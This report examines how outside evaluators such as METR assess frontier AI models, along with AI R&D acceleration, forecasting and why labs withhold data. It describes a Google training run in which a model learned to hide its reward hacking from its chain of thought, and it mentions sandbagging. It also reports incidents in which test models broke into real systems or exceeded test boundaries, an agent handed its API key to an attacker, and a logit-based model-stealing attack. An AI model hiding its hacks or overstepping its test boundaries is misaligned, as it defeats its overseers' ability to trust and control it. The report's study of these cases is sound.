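METR evaluated how far Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research and development before the model was deployed. The evaluation, published on 1 September 2026, relied more on information than on testing. Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks along with scores for its other models, answered a questionnaire about capabilities and factors relevant to controlling the model, and let METR interview a member of the team that tracks AI research at the company. METR also drew on its earlier study of four laboratories, and used a source it could not disclose to become more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities.

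To complement this, METR had ten business days of access through an API (an interface through which programs send requests to the model), with the reasoning visible. It ran three tests:

- Sunlight asks an agent to carry out open-ended research and write a report on it.
- Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.
- Language Model Conceptual Argumentation tests reasoning about concepts, using arguments that people have rated.

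Mythos 5.1 generally did better than public models. It did much better on the speedrun than Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, and METR considered this result consistent with an above-trend gain in some skills that matter for AI research. The model performed below expert level on the other two tests, which require more judgment. The Anthropic researcher METR interviewed had formed the same impression from working with the model.

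METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though it would noticeably speed up researchers. It reasoned that much of real research, unlike a timed contest, gives slow, expensive and sparse feedback, and that success depends more on foresight and on knowing which experiments are worth running. METR was tentative about this conclusion, which was reasonable given that it had only two tests of judgment.

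The evaluation shows fairly clearly what each kind of access contributed. METR could not have run 212 benchmarks itself in ten days, so Anthropic's scores gave it far more breadth, but it had to take them largely on trust. The interview helped it interpret the two weak results. METR still thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models specifically for tasks like the speedrun, which would make the most impressive result weaker evidence about research in general. A description of the training tasks might have settled this, but a few more days with the API would not have.

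The arrangement allowed ten business days, half of what AL1 requires. However, it included hundreds of internal scores, much more than the assertions about internal tests that AL1 requires.

METR (2026) states the terms in a note on independence. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could then review and edit. METR signed off on the final version, and Anthropic printed it in the system card. The sign-off means that METR accepts every sentence as published, but outsiders can't compare the drafts to see whether any edits by Anthropic removed or softened anything. Readers also can't judge how much weight the undisclosed source deserved.

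METR also limited the scope of its review. It did not try to verify whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it did not assess how Anthropic calculates the effect of AI on its pace of research. It did suspect that one input was too high, a survey estimate by Anthropic's technical staff that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. (Anthropic put the effect on overall progress at less than a factor of two.) In the system card, Anthropic accurately describes METR's findings as consistent with its own judgment that the risk was low, but a reader could easily take this to mean that METR had confirmed that the threshold had not been crossed, which it had not.

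Later evaluations followed the same pattern. METR (2026) had another ten business days for Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. It asked whether using the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Testing the model can help answer the first question, but no amount of access to it would be enough to answer the second, which is about the company's past.

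### What training records add

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October 2026, describes a training error that tests of a finished model could easily miss. During a training run, Google accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning a penalty for *reward hacking*, which means getting a good grade without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but does not work.

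Cheng quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the model was graded without access to its reasoning, it mentioned its hacks at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention its hacks less often.

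An outside tester who had only the finished model and its chain of thought, and who searched the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts, would have found far fewer than in an earlier version and might well have reported an improvement. A careful tester could have discovered the hacks by checking the solutions, as Google did, but would still not have known why the reasoning didn't mention them, or that it had become a poor guide to the model's conduct in general. The missing facts are in the training records, which show what the grader had access to, how the numbers changed over time, and what happened in the comparison run. An outsider cannot repeat that comparison without the means to retrain the model.

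Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model, so the figures are not evidence that Gemini 4 Argon itself hides its shortcuts. They do explain why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. An outside tester who wants to rely on a chain of thought needs to know whether the company has in fact avoided this during training, and must either see the training records or take the company's word. Snapshots, which AL1 already includes, would be a partial substitute for the records. A tester who ran the same tasks on an early and a late snapshot could notice that the hacks had persisted while mentions of them had become rarer.

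### Whether black-box access is enough

Black-box access is arguably enough for most decisions. Many releases are minor updates, for which Charnock and colleagues themselves suggest nothing deeper. Customers also have black-box access, so a black-box test with the safeguards on measures roughly what they will be able to do. And when such a test shows that a model is dangerous, the company can act on the result without knowing anything about the model's activations. Anthropic put biological safeguards on Fable 5.1, the generally available form of Mythos 5.1, on the basis of test scores and the opinions of experts who had used the model.

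METR's work on Mythos 5 in June also gives the claim some support. Its tests through the API suggested that the model was roughly on trend. Anthropic then shared a small amount of further evidence, which supported the same conclusion and made METR more confident in it.

In the same evaluation, METR said that it would need to develop more hard tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities by testing alone. One convincing success is enough to conclude that a model can do something, but to conclude that it can't, a tester has to rule out refusals, poor elicitation, sandbagging and bad luck. Each of these is easier to rule out with deeper access or more information. Decisions to release a model without extra safeguards usually depend on concluding that the model can't do something.

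Some decisions depend on information about the company rather than the model. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 rested on API access and some information from Anthropic, and METR thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research. For a broader view, METR refers readers to its later assessment of the company, which it based on "much more internal information". The two are compatible, but only the later one could estimate how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. A government worried about the pace of progress would have learned little about this from another month of black-box testing.

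Black-box access, with a helpful-only version of the model and the chain of thought, is probably enough for most releases. It is least adequate for large jumps in capability, where a false negative would do the most harm. Charnock and colleagues therefore want outside testers to have deeper access when the jump is larger. But someone has to estimate the jump before outside testing begins, when only the company has the scores needed to do it.

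## What internal data would tell forecasters

Forecasters have the same problem over a longer period. They try to predict several jumps in capability, and the newest scores they can see may belong to models that the laboratories have already surpassed. They lack four quantities in particular:

| Quantity | What outsiders have instead | Forecast it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of unreleased models, with the date staff got each one | Scores of released models, dated by launch | How capable today's best models are, and whether progress has sped up or jumped once |
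| Computing power used in training | Rough outside estimates | Whether a jump in scores will last |
| Efficiency gains from better methods | Guesses based on released models | How fast models would improve if spending on chips slowed |
| Share of research done by AI | Company statements and staff surveys | Whether faster progress will lead to faster progress still |

These quantities are most useful together. Suppose a new model scores far above the trend. If the laboratory trained it with five times the usual computing power, later models will probably fall back towards the trend, because no company can quintuple its spending every few months. If the gain came from better methods, the faster pace could continue for as long as researchers keep finding them. If AI is finding those methods, the pace could rise again with the next model.

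### The cost of seeing models late

The best-known public measure of progress is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of their successful attempts to get each task's length. It then runs a model on every task six times, fits an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success at each length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

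The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated for METR that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a forecaster who sees only models that are L months old underestimates the current horizon by a factor of

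2^(L/3.6)

which is 1.8 at three months and 3.2 at six. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If a laboratory had an unreleased model three months ahead of those, its horizon would be about 48 hours, more than a working week. Six months ahead, it would be about 86 hours.

The size of the error depends on the doubling time, and METR's estimates of that have varied:

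| Age of the newest visible model | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.1 |

The doubling time of seven months is roughly the long-run figure for 2019 to 2025. The 89-day figure is from January 2026, when METR (2026) recalculated the trend since 2024 with a larger set of tasks. The old set had given 109 days. The new tasks raised the estimated time horizon of GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, although the models themselves had not changed. A forecaster's error about a publicly available model can therefore be almost as large as the error a three-month delay would cause, and access to a laboratory's newest models would not correct it.

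Outside measurement adds further delay. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, publishes a time horizon only once the model is public, and skips some releases. After its update of 8 May 2026, METR's page listed no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

A steady delay does limited harm to a long-range forecast. Someone who extrapolates from six-month-old models will predict each milestone six months too late, and can correct for this if the delay is known. A change in the trend does more harm. Suppose the doubling time halves to 1.8 months. Six months later, the best internal model's horizon has grown about tenfold, but a forecaster who sees only six-month-old models can't detect the change. Even after correcting for the delay at the old rate, the forecaster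 will underestimate the current horizon by a factor of 3.2.

Forecasters can also react too strongly to the public data they do have. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR's Ajeya Cotra, describes a forecast made when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra's median guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Then Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after that model, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra decided that the guess had been too low. The November 2026 figure of 27 hours is close to the original median. METR used different tasks for that measurement, so the forecast may have been less accurate than this suggests, but one surprising model was weak grounds for abandoning it.

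### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine most of the missing quantities. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They spent most of the free model use Anthropic supplied on analysing data.

Besides the roughly 15 interviews and the figures on staffing and AI use, the team saw measurements from the two main stages of training. These are pretraining, in which a model learns from a vast body of text, and reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list, which also includes the computing power used in each area of training, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own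 analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and its forecasts for a future model. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, though it shared more than METR had expected. Without access to the models, METR relied on Anthropic's scores. This reliance is a smaller weakness when estimating a change of pace than in a safety test, because a consistent scoring error affects old and new models alike. It is more serious if Anthropic had begun to train its newer models on tasks resembling the benchmarks, since their scores would then rise faster than their general ability.

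Anthropic also told METR when each model became available to most employees. For a model the company never released, this is the only date that places it on the same timeline as publicly known models.

### Measuring the change of pace

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

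The interval understates the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give results from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny describes two explanations METR offers for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case more of the acceleration would be real. METR also warned that Anthropic's models were increasingly close to the benchmarks' ceiling.

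The unreleased models made the most difference to a disagreement about the shape of the curve. They fit badly with the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz writes that one could argue for that view from public models alone. Including the recent internal models also raised the estimate to about 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

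A one-time jump in progress and a lasting increase in its rate lead to very different forecasts. After a single jump worth six months of progress, a company stays six months ahead of its old trend. If the rate of progress doubles, the company is one year ahead after a year and two years ahead after two. However, METR thought a slow stretch before late 2025 might have made the later increase look larger than it was.

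METR drew on redacted evidence as well as benchmarks to reach its overall judgment. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

That judgment leaves out tasks whose results are hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks that METR gave to models. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers judged useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing a research direction is more like these tasks than like coding, Anthropic's benchmark scores could improve twice as fast while the hardest part of its research speeds up much less. A forecaster could not tell whether this is happening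 from more internal scores of the same sort.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but said this judgment was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

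METR's main estimate puts progress at about 1.9 times the old rate. If the contributions to the speedup simply add together, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would still be about 1.2 times the old rate.

Researchers also told METR that AI let them try far more experiments. They used to skip some because each idea took a day or two to implement. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers described "signs of life". Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

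In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from the estimate and calculates, in three steps, how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Cotra did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

1. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If better methods normally supply a share s of the growth, and compute keeps growing as before, then doubling the overall rate requires methods to improve at (1 + s)/s times their old rate. That is 3 times if s is a half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
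2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. With the same computing power, researchers' effective work must then rise by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so maintaining the faster pace takes a growing amount of work. Cotra's rough figure for the speed-up needed by now is 10 times.

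In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that their most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra found the agreement surprisingly good, but it is weak confirmation. Outsiders do not know how much weight researchers' work should have in the second step. Tripling the rate of discovery takes 5.2 times as much work if the weight is two thirds, and 27 times as much if it is one third.

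The polls are poor evidence too. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a more formal survey, in which Anthropic asked its staff about using its model, when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report for February. METR thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence, including its own tests.

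Estimates from public information differ widely. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, and 1.6 times shortly before the announcement of Mythos Preview. Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers from a figure the company had published for the second quarter, but other people at METR disagreed with the modelling. These estimates cover different periods and kinds of work, so they need not agree with one another or with the polls, but they give a forecaster little basis for choosing between a modest speed-up and a very large one.

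If researchers are working ten times faster and each new model speeds them up further, Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If experiments or a shortage of good ideas limit progress, the pace may level off. Anthropic's data on bottlenecks would be directly relevant to which outcome is more likely, but the company redacted METR's account of those bottlenecks.

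### What Anthropic withheld

METR's table of evidence it could not describe publicly includes much of the information forecasters lack, such as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers of the published assessment learn how the pace changed and what METR thinks caused it, but do not see most of the evidence for that opinion.

Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the information could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR neither endorsed nor disputed Anthropic's reason, but said readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". It also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would probably have resolved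 some disagreements and created new ones.

Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and improving capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. Forecasters would have learned from the result whether safety research was keeping its share of resources as the pace rose.

METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without this conflict of interest reviewed that person's work. METR also noted more generally that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Neither disclosure shows that the estimate is biased, but both matter to readers who must trust METR about evidence they cannot see.

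### Two versions of the August risk report

In its companion review, METR could compare the risk report Anthropic published in August with the private version. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two.

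According to Brinsa, METR used the private figures to work out what one leading indicator meant for the pace of research, and got a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR suggested that describing this as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two. The public wording accurately described the central estimate, but two was also the company's threshold, and readers could not tell from that wording how close the estimate was or that Anthropic itself thought it might already have passed the threshold. The private figures help explain why METR thought the July models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

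The threshold also uses a different baseline from METR's estimate. As Cotra describes Anthropic's policy, the company must compare its progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. METR used the rate from March 2024 to October 2025 instead, and part of that period may have been unusually slow. An acceleration of 1.9 on METR's baseline could therefore be smaller on the policy's. Cotra still interpreted the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. A forecaster would need the scores and dates behind both baselines to check that conclusion.

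### Whether access settles the disagreement

METR's team had better data than almost any other outsider, yet its members still disagreed about whether progress had roughly doubled. Access did change some opinions. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected substantial acceleration. He also quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The result did not surprise Mowshowitz. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing such a speed-up in public, and a system card six weeks earlier had put it at 1.5 times or more. METR's access was valuable partly because it gave sceptical outsiders a reason to believe what the companies were already telling them.

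Anthropic's staff and US adults differ more about what AI will be able to do by 2030 than about what it can do now. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys that Anthropic ran in August 2026. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of those staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, gives the samples as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, and reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

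Private information could explain some of this gap, because staff use models before the public does and some see the training results that METR saw. But if knowledge of stronger models were the main cause, one might expect staff to also rate present abilities much higher, unless both groups were answering about the models on sale. Their similar answers suggest that the groups differ mainly in what they expect present abilities to lead to.

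Selection, rather than inside information, is a plausible reason that AI company staff expect rapid progress. People who expect AI to advance quickly have more reason to join an AI company, and those who doubt it have more reason to leave. Staff may also have a financial interest in optimism. A survey could test the role of inside information by comparing new employees with long-serving ones, and people who see training results with colleagues who do not. If new employees were as confident of rapid progress on their first day as everyone else, inside information could not be the main reason for that confidence.

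Sacher and colleagues prefer an explanation based on experience. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% reported that a task suited to AI took them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, to about the same degree. The groups therefore seem to agree about how automation affects jobs but disagree about how much automation is coming. People outside the company could gain the same experience by using the same tools for similar work. But the two groups also have different jobs. An AI that could do most of a programmer's work might do little of a nurse's, so some of the gap in predictions about people's own jobs could remain even if everyone agreed about AI. The question about a Nobel-level discovery avoids this problem because it is the same for everyone.

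Inside knowledge did not produce agreement about an earlier forecast either. In March 2025 Anthropic predicted that AI matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave reasons to doubt this. The forecast period has not ended, but in November 2026 Anthropic still judged that its newest model could not replace its research staff.

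Predictions can also seem to disagree more than they do when they concern different milestones. If a panel of forecasters expected AI to outperform good professionals in every desk job only around 2050, that would not directly contradict the answers of Anthropic's staff. AI could make a discovery that wins a Nobel Prize while remaining worse than good professionals at many jobs, so the same person could consistently expect the discovery by 2030 and the broader milestone around 2050.

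Even so, a head start of three or six months could not by itself explain forecasts that differ by many years. If two forecasters extrapolate the same trend towards the same milestone, the one who sees newer models will predict it only a few months earlier. To differ by a decade or more, they must disagree about whether the trend will continue, speed up or run into limits. Anthropic's data on methods and bottlenecks could narrow that disagreement more than early access to its models would, but the METR team's differences suggest that some of it would remain.

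## Why laboratories withhold data

The internal data that would help forecasters most, on training methods and research bottlenecks, would also be the most useful to Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training, and some could help malicious actors. Laboratories also withhold data because of lawsuits, the cost of staff time and their dealings with governments. Many of these are good reasons to keep data from the public or rivals, but not from a regulator who can hold it in confidence.

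### Competition

A better training method gives a company an advantage only while its competitors lack it, and a competent team may need only a page of description to copy it. Even a hint can save a rival money. Suppose a laboratory tries ten approaches at $20 million each and one works. A rival trying the same ten in random order would, on average, pay for four or five failures first, so knowing which one worked would save it about $90 million. The existence of a result can therefore be as sensitive as its details. METR found that some of the material Anthropic redacted from its November 2026 assessment was hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

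Sam McCandlish defended those redactions on X. According to Brinsa, citing an Associated Press report, McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is partly a safety argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", and a company that thinks AI is moving too fast has a reason not to help its rivals speed up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

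On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic asking for the unredacted report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, gave the same reasons as McCandlish and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same title, replied the same day that reasons for not publishing the material did not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence. He gave Anthropic until 11 December.

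Byrne has a point, since a committee of MPs does not train models. Anthropic may be more worried about losing control of the material. METR saw it under an agreement that let Anthropic remove it from anything METR published, but a Commons committee decides for itself what evidence to publish. In December 2018 another committee published internal Facebook emails that a Californian court had sealed. Letting members read the report on Anthropic's premises, without taking copies, would reduce that risk.

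How much a company needs to hide depends on the question being studied. In METR's pilot study of rogue deployments at four companies, the redactions hid nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Evidence about how fast a company is improving its models overlaps much more with its trade secrets. Companies can also answer some questions about a design without describing it. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) notes that all four companies told METR they did not use architectures that let a model think in "neuralese" (internal signals that people can't read) instead of English.

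Secrecy about safety work hurts the companies themselves. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that researchers at AI companies read competitors' system cards and risk reports to learn how to handle practical problems such as monitoring, but that these documents seldom give enough detail. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outside scientists can tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. Cotra acknowledges, however, that publishing all AI research would essentially wipe out the companies' very valuable intellectual property and give up much of the US lead over China. Publishing evidence about safety practices would do far less damage, though that evidence is sometimes hard to separate from the rest of the research.

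### Security

Some forms of access reveal a model's design to anyone who can do the arithmetic. To choose its next word, a language model takes a list of *d* internal numbers, *h*, and multiplies it by a matrix *W* that has one row for each word in its vocabulary:

scores = W × h

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 words, while the model's width, *d*, is only a few thousand. Each list of scores has one entry per word, but all the lists lie in a space of only *d* dimensions. An attacker who collects more than *d* lists from different prompts can find *d* by counting how many are linearly independent. Log-probabilities differ from the scores only by a constant for each prompt, so they work almost as well.

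Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For less than $20, they recovered the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but withheld it at OpenAI's request. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

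The attack recovers only one of a model's many layers, and the model's width is a fairly minor secret. That makes it a better reason to limit what anonymous customers can see than to refuse log-probabilities to a few testers who have signed an agreement and whose queries the company can log. Giving testers a helpful-only version is riskier than giving them log-probabilities, because someone who stole a tester's login would not need a jailbreak to misuse the model.

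Evaluators do get attacked, and METR (2026) described two incidents from that year. In March, a METR researcher who had no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A software flaw silently disabled the login check and exposed the server to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, the credential that lets a program use a company's models, and the agent provided it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 in credits. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations use so many credits and the developer had provided them for free.

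In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving away their logins. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a query tool with a bug that could have let someone read unpublished evaluation data, including some outputs from sensitive models that had been stored in the tool's database by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had also probed the tool, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read any private data.

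METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), published only weeks before the first incident, describes its precautions. Only the researchers evaluating a non-public model can see its outputs, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering awkward questions. METR treats confirming that it *doesn't* have access to a model as a possible leak, because listeners could work out by elimination which models it does have access to. These barriers worked in March, when the stolen key gave access only to public models. They partly failed in May, and METR was lucky that the person who found the bug was honest. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and added alerts for unusual spending.

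Each additional evaluator gives attackers another target. If five evaluators each had a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, and the breaches were independent, the chance of at least one would be almost 10%. Laboratories are not secure either. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement on METR's situation that includes the view that security probably isn't good enough to stop adversaries from stealing dangerous models. A laboratory can avoid much of the added risk by having evaluators do the most sensitive work on the laboratory's own systems.

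The tests can also cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models being tested without cyber safeguards broke into real computer systems. The models reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment at an outside company. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside partners. These incidents are a good reason for a laboratory to inspect an evaluator's test environment before providing a model without safeguards, but they have little bearing on whether it should share training records, because sharing records doesn't involve running a model.

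### Misuse

A test score is usually much less dangerous than the transcript behind it. Anthropic could publish Mythos 5.1's results on the DNA-screening test without helping anyone make a weapon, but the designs that passed and the prompts that produced them might help someone. The transcript of a successful hacking test may contain a working attack on software that people still use. Details of a model's safeguards are also sensitive, since a list of jailbreaks that almost worked would give attackers a place to start.

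Biologists argued over withholding dangerous data in 2011, after two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Officials considered giving those details only to scientists with a legitimate need for them, but this proved hard to organise quickly. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after reading revised manuscripts, and the journals published both papers in full. AI laboratories have an easier problem because a few government specialists could check most of their dangerous results, whereas flu researchers and health agencies all over the world had a claim to see the virus data.

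Secrecy about software flaws can be temporary. Security researchers commonly tell a program's maintainers about a flaw in private and publish it once there is a fix or a deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days. A laboratory could do the same with hacking transcripts and jailbreaks, but not with most biological results, because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities that quickly.

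A company could also use the danger of misuse as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result. Readers of a redacted report cannot check whether the missing passages were dangerous, but a government tester with the full version could.

### Trade secrets and public records

US law protects a trade secret only if the information is valuable because others don't know it and the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Unlike a patented invention, a trade secret permanently loses its protection when its owner publishes it. A laboratory's lawyers may object to sharing training records informally, even with an evaluator they trust, because a court could later treat this as a failure to take reasonable measures.

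Sharing under a written confidentiality agreement generally counts as reasonable care, and companies routinely share secrets with suppliers this way. The law can also protect secrets that a company gives to a government. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about test data that a pesticide maker had submitted to a regulator, the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government might owe the company compensation if it had promised confidentiality and then disclosed the data. Trade-secret law thus affects how a laboratory should share its records, but seldom prevents it from sharing them with a regulator.

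A laboratory may still worry that a rival or a journalist will ask the regulator for its data. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but its Exemption 4 exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from companies. Many courts used to require evidence that releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), holding that Exemption 4 applies at least when the owner customarily keeps the information private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

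Training records that a laboratory guards closely and shares with CAISI under a confidentiality agreement fit that description well. CAISI's own test results are a harder case because the agency produced them itself. Where they don't reveal what the company supplied, CAISI might have to rely on another exemption or on classification to withhold them. A laboratory has more legal certainty about the documents it hands over than about what the government discovers by testing its model.

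### Antitrust law and lawsuits

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information can break the law if it helps companies coordinate their prices or output. A laboratory takes little risk by telling a rival about a new jailbreak, but much more by sharing an unreleased model's launch date and price. Agreeing to delay releases is riskier still, even for safety reasons. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because competitors cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

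Rivals can still learn about each other's safety work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. Cotra is more pessimistic about private exchanges of detailed information, which are socially and legally difficult, and writes that an attempted programme between laboratories ran into great difficulty in practice. Publishing the evidence avoids most of these problems, as does having an independent body collect data from each company and pass on only the safety findings. Antitrust law is no reason to withhold data from a regulator, because a regulator is not a competitor.

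Lawsuits are a more general worry, because test results can become evidence. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and its managers went ahead with the design anyway. Someone injured with an AI model's help would look for similar evidence that the developer had known of the danger. A confidentiality agreement offers little protection, since a court can order the company or its evaluator to produce documents. Sharing can even make a company's position worse, because most US appeals courts that have considered the question don't let a company show its lawyers' privileged analysis to a government agency and then withhold it from people who sue.

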